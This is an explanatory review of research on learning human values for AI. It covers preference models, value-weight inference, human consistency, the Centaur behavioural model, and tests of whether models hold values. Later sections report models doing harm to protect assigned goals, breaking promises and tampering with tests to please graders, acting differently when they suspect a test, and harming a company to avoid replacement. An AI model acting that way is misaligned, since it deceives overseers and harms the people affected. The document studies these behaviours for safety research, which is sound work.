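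De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, which goes further than the argument supports. Tracing instrumental values back to basic ones reduces how much a machine has to learn, but the basic ones could still be numerous and hard to compare. The method works best where an outcome threatens something nearly everybody cares about, as scorpions and catastrophes do. It is less useful when an outcome helps one basic value and harms another, because the answer then depends on how much each value matters to that person. Inferring values from actions also remains ambiguous, since Miriam may have been vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted.

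De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should act on values that rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. The machine could help him smoke, or it could go by what he would want if he knew the facts. Even a perfect record of his values and beliefs would not settle which it should do.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

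Some critics think that better models of preference would not solve the underlying problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes three assumptions that alignment research took largely from economics: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls this approach *preferentist* and rejects it.

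One objection is that a ranking loses the meaning of the values behind it. Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, and "option A ranks above option B" does neither. Another is that some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both. Someone choosing between a job near her ageing parents and a job doing research she loves may find that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year should make the research job better. It usually doesn't, so the jobs seem to be neither ranked nor equal, and no pair of numbers can represent that.

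Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. A good human assistant, for example, wouldn't forge a signature even if their employer strongly preferred it.

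This is a convincing reason not to treat satisfying preferences as the whole of good conduct, but an assistant still needs to learn what people want. Any plausible standard for an assistant will include serving the person it works for, so the program that does Ben's shopping has to find out whether he likes anchovies. People negotiating a standard would also be expressing preferences about it, and the critics' objections would apply to those preferences too.

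### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate their weighted sum of named values with a driver who can take either of two routes. The one through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because it is quick but uses a lot of fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

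- city centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

So the driver takes the motorway, even though it is slower and the driver gives time more weight than fuel. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the driver cares more about fuel than time. The weights also depend on the units used for time and fuel, so they don't directly measure importance.

The program first learns what sustainability means on these roads from pairs of routes, each pair labelled with a figure for how much better one route serves sustainability than the other. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL to a particular driver's routes to find the weights that would produce them.

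Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents only. In one test, a firefighter has to balance professional good practice against saving people at all costs. The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002 and predicted over 99% of their preferences between pairs of action sequences. The other test used part of Shanghai's road network and three values. There the program predicted preferences well but sometimes got the weights wrong:

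| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program assigns it a fair amount of weight in the driver's values. Driving on faster roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so the program can shift weight between speed and sustainability without changing the predicted routes. The mistake would matter if the driver bought an electric car, or if a helper used the learned weights to suggest a charity.

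These tests were also easier than real life. The agents did decide by a weighted sum of the listed values, and in the second stage the researchers gave the program each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The method assumes that everyone understands each value the same way, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept is doubtful in a multicultural society. They also suggest that weights may change with context, for example, when a driver who normally cares most about speed enters a crowded neighbourhood. They have not yet tested the method on records of real people making a series of decisions.

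### People bargain differently when they are training an AI

All of these accounts need evidence about people, and people may behave differently because they know a machine is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

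*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. Each participant accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half supposedly from another person and half from an AI. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 of the 213 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others, while the two groups treated fair offers about the same.

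Participants might have rejected unfair offers only to get better offers for themselves later. So in the second experiment, one group of 107 were told that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the 101 who were told nothing about training. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports that the result was much the same when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI. But rejecting an unfair offer cost participants little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them 15 cents at most.

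The 2024 experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. These experiments added a second session, in which the researchers told people that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept playing the new way. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. If they are right, collecting the demonstrations changed how people behaved afterwards, without necessarily changing what they valued.

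It isn't clear what the trainers were trying to do. Kool told the university that they may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the set-up may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports this. In three further experiments, some participants trained an AI to *respond* to proposals that they or others would make later. These participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have paid them at once and taught the AI to accept low offers from them.

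A program that learned from the trainers would expect people to reject low offers more often than they normally do. People's ordinary behaviour may show their true preference, and the trainers' behaviour may be a distortion of it. Or perhaps thinking of their answers as an example brought the trainers closer to what they believe is right, and the others were settling for the money. We can't tell which from the choices alone. The same doubt arises when people present themselves as more analytical because they expect an AI to assess them.

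### The same patients, a different answer

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when the situation hasn't changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants, 30 in one study and 82 in another, answered 60 such questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions were repeated with the patients and their details in a different order.

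When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals rarely changed their answers, and in the second study they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. They were less consistent on controversial pairs. In one such pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. The answers split 53% to 47%, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. Across the controversial pairs in both studies, they did so 10% to 18% of the time on average.

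Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, out of 1,410 who took part. Each patient now had eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. This measure makes people look steadier than they are, because the "usual answer" is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer 34% of the time on average, so a rate of 20% is far from what a firm opinion would produce.

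We should expect some of this inconsistency even from people with perfectly stable values. A noisily rational person often changes their answer when two options are nearly equal in value, and Keswani and colleagues found more changes on comparisons that were close by the participant's own standards. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since people who took longer to answer were less consistent.

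But the way some people made decisions seems to have been changing too. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often that participant's models agreed. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the models agreed. Constant noise around fixed values would also make the models disagree, but the disagreement wouldn't grow with time. Programs trained on participants' choices made 5% to 16% more errors for those whose answers and models were both unstable than for stable participants.

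People who took more features into account were less consistent. Someone who followed a single rule, such as always choosing the patient with more children, would be almost perfectly consistent. Consistency should therefore not be treated as a sign of better judgement, and training an AI only on the most consistent participants would tend to favour simple rules.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, but their choices alone don't show why. One participant may have thought about it and decided that a patient's weight shouldn't matter, in which case an AI should learn from the later answers. Another may have got tired of reading eight lines about each patient, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide.

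## How can one tell a learned value from a learned pattern?

Being consistent or resembling people doesn't show that a machine trained on human behaviour has learned people's values. A program that always gives the same answer may have no values, and consistency isn't necessary for having them, since people who change their answers about the same two kidney patients still have values. Researchers need tests that would give different results for a learned value and a surface pattern.

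Suppose a hotel trains an email assistant on years of replies by a receptionist who always warned guests about noisy rooms. The assistant now gives the same warnings. It may have learned to be honest with guests, or it may have learned to add a sentence about traffic whenever rooms 12 to 18 come up. Four tests would help to tell these apart:

| Test | Passing it at the hotel | What passing shows |
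|---|---|---|
| Consistency across wordings | The assistant gives the warning whether a guest asks "Is it quiet?" or "Would a light sleeper be happy there?" | Its answers depend on what a question means, whatever the phrasing |
| Transfer to unfamiliar cases | It mentions a broken lift, though none of the receptionist's emails did | What it learned reaches beyond the training examples |
| Action at a cost | It still gives the warning after the manager tells it to fill every room | The value affects its choices when something else pulls the other way |
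| Altering an internal representation | Researchers suppress the activity in the network that stands for "this would mislead the guest", and the warnings stop | The behaviour depends on that representation |

An assistant could pass the first two tests without being guided by honesty, since a dishonest hotel could also use a program that reliably recognises what misleads guests. The third test comes closer to showing that honesty guides the assistant's choices, and the fourth checks where the behaviour comes from.

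### Do the answers hold together?

Two papers from 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices formed a coherent ranking, more so in larger models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave models surveys of cultural values and found that the answers were unstable when the question format changed.

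A later experiment suggests that both could be right. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They listed 14 goals and 18 harms, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They fitted a score to each item, using the same two-option formula that developers use for reward models. A single scale predicted which item the model preferred in 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms.

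The scores also predicted answers to a different kind of question. Jaipersaud and Creager paired every goal with every harm and asked whether the model would commit the harm to protect the goal. If G is the importance of the goal and H the severity of the harm, their model of the answers was

log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ a + b × G − c × H

where a, b and c are constants. This explained 56% of the variation among conflicts that they had left out when fitting the constants. An important goal made the harm more likely by about the same amount whichever harm it was.

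However, the answers changed a lot when Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. On average, the log-odds of choosing harm in a scenario were 1.10 times the log-odds in the bare question, minus 7.53. If the model had chosen a harm 99.9% of the time when asked directly, it would choose the same harm only about 52% of the time in a scenario. The ranking of the conflicts by how likely the model was to choose harm stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.69. So a model can have a fairly coherent ranking and still give different answers when the presentation changes.

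The length of an answer can matter too. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should make her health condition public. Disclosing it would serve honesty and courage, among other values, while keeping quiet would serve privacy and independence. In the short version, the model picked an action, and the researchers estimated from its choices how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most.

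The two sets of value rankings correlated only weakly. Training the models on human preferences made them slightly more consistent. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements, since a writer may open with the most obvious argument even if a different one determines the conclusion. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Still, somebody who used the short answers to predict which values would come first in a long answer would often have been wrong.

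Models answer questions about values much more like people do when a prompt tells them what to value. *Teaching Values to Machines* gave seven models a standard values questionnaire, using a prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". In people, some values tend to go together and others conflict. For example, people who care most about status and success tend to care less about the welfare of others. The models reproduced this pattern closely, with similarity scores of about 0.8 out of 1.

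This shows that the models represent how human values relate to one another, but the values came from the prompt. In another test, the researchers replaced the description with a questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in, so the new model had to work out the values from the answers. Its behaviour matched human patterns less well, with the average correlation falling from 0.59 to 0.42.

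### Do the lessons carry over to new cases?

The largest attempt to train a model on recorded human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning categories. They trained the model only to predict what each person chose, which is behavioural cloning.

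Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose records they had kept out of training. Its average loss, on the logarithmic measure used for cloning, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for the specific tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

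Centaur also did well on some tasks that differed from its training data. One experiment in that data involved spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than either competing model. It did the same when a gambling task had three options instead of two. It also outperformed Llama on a test of logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

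Critics replied that Centaur might be predicting choices without using the task. People's choices form patterns over time. Somebody who has pressed the same key five times in a row, for example, may well press it again. Xie and Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that Centaur beat the specialised models even when given no task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the history of choices was removed.

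In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. With the instructions deleted, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the past choices left, it beat them on two. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four, which it could not have done by obeying. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

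The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur had to predict what a participant would do, and the record below the instruction showed that the participant was plainly doing something else. A psychologist reading the same page would have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions on all four tasks, so it was getting some information from them.

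In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested more thoroughly the shortcut explanation, that models need only the history of choices. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and removed different parts of the text in about thirty experiments. When they replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Some of that loss may have occurred because the altered text was strange, but the result is still hard to reconcile with models that rely only on past choices.

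In the same study, all 14 trained models predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best untrained model did, but only three beat it on 18 experiments from outside the training set. Model size hardly mattered for the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, but it mattered a lot for the new ones. Much of what the models learned from the choices was therefore specific to the kinds of experiment they had seen.

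A model can also predict people well and still behave unlike them when it makes its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a game with two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds these rates swap. If a player changes machines once in 100 rounds, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a program that followed the rule by itself would never change machines.

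When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. In another gambling task, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left, but Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

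Even an imperfect copy of people may contain information about how they decide. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, had AI agents run experiments on Centaur instead of people. In each experiment, Centaur chose between two products described by up to five ratings, some more reliable than others. Over 25 rounds, the agents proposed theories of its choices, designed experiments to distinguish between them, and rewrote whichever theory did worse.

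In the best theory to come out of this, people look at the ratings in order of reliability and stop if one shows a relatively large difference. If none does, they add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. Jagadish and colleagues tested the theory on ten human experiments, where its mean squared error was 0.021. Two classic theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161, and the best theories that the same method had produced from those ten experiments had an error of 0.018. Centaur had therefore captured something about how people weigh considerations against each other, at least in a task close to its training data.

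Predicting behaviour is still a long way from learning values. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Even a perfect version of Centaur would only predict that the man in the café will eat the cake, whether or not the cake is good for him.

Transfer can also fail in systems with a clear goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through small mazes drawn in text. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always got the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Keys are worth having in most games, and the model seems to have kept some of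 that pattern even when the key didn't help it reach the goal.

### What happens when the value costs something?

The conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager set up are a direct test of this kind, because the model has to give up its assigned goal in order to avoid a harm. They presented the same 94 conflicts in several ways:

| How the model met the conflict | Responses that did the harm |
|---|---|
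| A story, answered with one letter | 38% |
| The same story, answered in a sentence | 48% |
| The same story, answered with a command to a software tool | 74% |
| An inbox, with the harmful option pointed out | 45% |
| An open inbox, where the model had to work out which action protected the goal | 25% |
| An inbox it had to search first | 3% |

A model guided by a settled aversion to harm should not do harm much more often just because it has to answer with a command, but that requirement raised the rate from 48% to 74%. A hotel that tested its assistant by asking what it *would* tell a guest could therefore be quite misled about the emails it would send.

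The model did the harm in only 3% of runs, but 84% of runs ended without it either doing the harm or declining to. Of the remaining runs, roughly one in six ended in harm. Most of the apparent restraint came from the model not reaching the decision, and a more capable model might reach it more often.

In another part of the study, the model first chose between harm and refusal with a single letter and then had to act. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after choosing harm and 3% of the time after choosing refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager take this as evidence that the model's stated preference carries over into action.

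But they had inserted many of those letters themselves, including some the model would rarely have chosen. Taking the model's original preference into account barely improved their predictions of what it did next. The model acted on the answer in the transcript, whoever had put it there. This looks more like a tendency to continue a text consistently than like a value, because someone who cared about avoiding the harm would have objected to the answer attributed to them.

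Everyday tact involves a milder conflict between values. People who want to be both kind and informative about a friend's one-star cake tend to say something like "not amazing". In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about a friend's cake, given the speaker's real opinion from one star to five. They assumed the speaker is noisily rational and maximises a weighted sum of three things: giving accurate information, making the friend feel good, and coming across as someone who cares about both. They inferred the weights from the models' answers, much as IRL does.

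Without special instructions, models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. Telling a model to be kind or informative shifted these weights in the expected direction, but further than the same request shifts people's. The balance between honesty and kindness in these models seems to be partly under the user's control. Users may want that in an assistant, but it makes weights measured under one set of instructions a poor guide to how the model will behave under another.

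Murthy and colleagues also tracked smaller models during training on human feedback. The choice of starting model and the text it was first trained on seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback data did.

### Does anything inside the model stand for the value?

Behaviour can't show whether a model's honest answers come from a representation of honesty. Researchers look for representations with *probes*, small programs trained to read a particular fact from the activity inside a network. Arghal and colleagues used probes on their maze-solver and recovered a rough map of the maze, showing the model's position and the goal, as well as several of its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, including some that were wrong for the real maze.

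A probe shows only that a network carries some information, which may have no effect on what the network does. The fourth test therefore requires researchers to change the representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed a representation of the board, and that representation influenced the moves it predicted. Training on a record of behaviour can therefore produce more than a list of common sequences. Researchers can check a representation of the board against the real board, but they have no such check for a representation of what is worth doing, and labelling it correctly is as hard as labelling the neurons of Alice the poker player.

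One recent experiment altered something closer to a motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found an internal representation of the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's work during training, in its model Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So some of its behaviour in training depended on its representation of the grader.

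### Learning to please the grader

This raises the possibility that a model has learned neither a value nor a shallow pattern, but to do whatever its grader rewards. Suppose the hotel scores each of the assistant's emails and gives high marks for warnings. An assistant that aims for high marks will give the warnings in any wording, extend them to broken lifts, and give them even when they lose a booking. It will pass the first three tests as long as it expects honesty to score well, but it would stop giving the warnings if it came to expect higher marks for full rooms.

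Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They changed what a model believes about its grader, where a belief means information that the model recalls and acts on. To do this, they trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and that users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often the copies used the first style:

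gap = (rate when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Both preferences have to change together because early trials showed that if a model learns only that the grader likes a style, it may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The model trained to please graders favoured graders over users by 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

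Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a single training run of OpenAI's model o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so training had specifically increased the grader's influence.

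The choice between two styles of code doesn't matter much, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. This time the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
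|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The 9% figure is more revealing because it shows that the model could keep its word nearly every time, and did so when it believed the grader would reward it. An evaluator who saw only that condition would probably have called the model honest. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify official reports, gave a similar pattern.

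This is good evidence that grader-pleasing can grow during training, but it comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. A large gap shows only that the grader outweighed the other parties named in the documents, not that the grader is all that matters to a model.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in which they learned to tamper with the tests used to mark their work. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the first model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the second, it was 15 points compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned tampering, so the models had apparently learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader as well as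 how to tamper with tests.

### When a model recognises the test

All the behavioural tests assume that a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test may act differently. Suppose the hotel's assistant is always honest when it suspects a test, and honest 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of the hotel's tests and 10% of its real emails, it will be honest in 96% of the tests but only 64% of the emails. More tests of the same kind would make the hotel more confident in the 96% figure, which overstates how honest the assistant is in real emails.

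Højmark and colleagues give examples of this from early attempts in which they told models what the grader wanted. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another thought the stated preference was a trap and chose what OpenAI's leadership wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. Each model gave the answer that looks better, but the first did so to please a grader. The researchers picked these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

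Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of these cases. In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested does the most damage to tests of whether it will give something up to act on a value, because a scenario that sets honesty against a task looks just like something an evaluator would write. It does less damage to experiments that change a model's beliefs or internal representations without announcing it. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into models instead of stating them in the prompt, and they found no clear case of a model doubting those beliefs. They are not sure the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice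 that someone had altered its beliefs and hide what it would otherwise have done.

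## Do good examples teach a model the reasons behind them?

Two models can learn different values from identical examples if they were first trained on different documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on AI-written documents about how the model behaves and why. One copy's documents explained its preferences for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses those cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

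The technique is meant for more serious values. Some companies write a document, called a *model spec* or a *constitution*, that describes how they want a model to behave. They usually teach this behaviour by fine-tuning the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues add a stage they call model spec midtraining between general pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied documents that discuss the spec.

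Both copies saw the same cheese conversations, so those conversations can't explain why the copies ended up different. To test whether the conversations had any effect, Li and colleagues trained other copies on the documents and on ordinary instruction-following, without the cheese conversations. These copies showed the intended value less strongly than copies trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

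The cheese conversations could reflect a concern for affordability, a fondness for America, or no wider value. Rewards are ambiguous in the same way, and adding more conversations about the same cheeses wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. If a model trained on such examples learns a reason behind them, the reason must come from somewhere else, usually from pretraining, though in this experiment the developers wrote it down.

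An outside group, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They wanted to know whether documents and examples achieve more together than their separate effects would add up to. If T is how often a model shows the value, that extra effect is

extra = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

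Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with the examples, 60% with the documents and 70% with both. The extra effect of combining them is then 70 − 52 − 60 + 50 = 8 points. Of twelve such measurements, covering six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too small to distinguish from zero. In three of the models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese examples than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so their own figures are noisy. Still, the evidence that the documents influence a model is much stronger than the evidence that the examples then strengthen the effect of the reasons in those documents.

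### Agents that learn they may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a test of harmful conduct from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment was about self-preservation. It explained how a fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were short conversations with one question and one answer, so they looked nothing like the test. For comparison, other copies of the models trained without the documents, on the same kind of examples with the assistant's reasoning included. Baines and colleagues later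 reran the test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table shows how often the models did harm.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Same, rerun | Qwen3-32B | Same, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The rerun's results are close to the original figures. For Qwen2.5, the documents made a very large difference. For Qwen3, the examples alone produced most of the reduction, and in the rerun the documents lowered the figure by only another three points.

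Baines and colleagues then replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. Their retrained Qwen2.5 did harm 6% of the time with no bad examples. That rate rose to 31% when 2% of the examples were bad and returned to 67% when 20% were. A copy without the documents already did harm 65% of the time when 2% of the examples were bad. The documents therefore gave some protection against mistakes in the training data, though less than a developer would want.

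### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Developers disagree about how far a spec should rely on rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), says that clear rules are more predictable but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgement can adapt to new situations. Others worry that explanations are too vague to constrain a model when it matters.

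A bare rule might require the hotel's email assistant to warn guests about noise in rooms 12 to 18. An explained rule would add that guests rely on the hotel to mention anything that could spoil their stay. A more detailed set of rules would also list broken lifts, building work and cold showers. The explanation covers problems that nobody listed, but it leaves the assistant more room to decide that a particular problem doesn't count.

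Li and colleagues compared these options on the Qwen models, using three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for each. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful conduct compared with the rules alone.

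The explanations had a clearer advantage in how the models reasoned. After training on bare rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this at a rate of 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. So explanations helped the models apply their rules as intended, but adding more rules alone also made the models safer.

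In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found much less benefit from reasons. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the maze experiment, on three constitutions. These again shared five rules, one of which used the same lists of cheeses. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from American interests. Under it, for example, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. When the researchers asked about the models' choices, those trained on the second and third constitutions gave the reasons in their own constitutions.

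Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests that had been reworded as mathematics problems. All three models became about equally harmful and argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often, including the model that had learned a reason for the rule. Given a request about spending on stolen credit cards without getting caught, one model reasoned that the crime wasn't violent, and another that the user only wanted an analysis.

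The two experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules, and a reason that helps a model interpret a rule may not stop it from breaking that rule when it is directly rewarded for doing so. The reason in the American constitution was also poor. It concerns the reputation of American AI and has little to do with the person whose card was stolen, so a model could accept it and still see nothing wrong with a crime that nobody would trace back to the model. But Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between the constitutions even before the harmful training. They used one model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could have missed a small benefit.

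In all of these experiments, the developers wrote the reasons themselves. *Beyond Preferences* (2026, not the 2024 paper with a similar title) describes a way to build a constitution from reasons and values that people state in their own words. Survey respondents overwhelmingly preferred this constitution to one built with an earlier method. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks, but the model trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics and safety more in its answers.

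### Examples that show their reasoning

Reasons can also appear in the examples themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests like the one above. The main measure was Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging a rival's research and framing somebody for a crime. The rate was 22% at the start.

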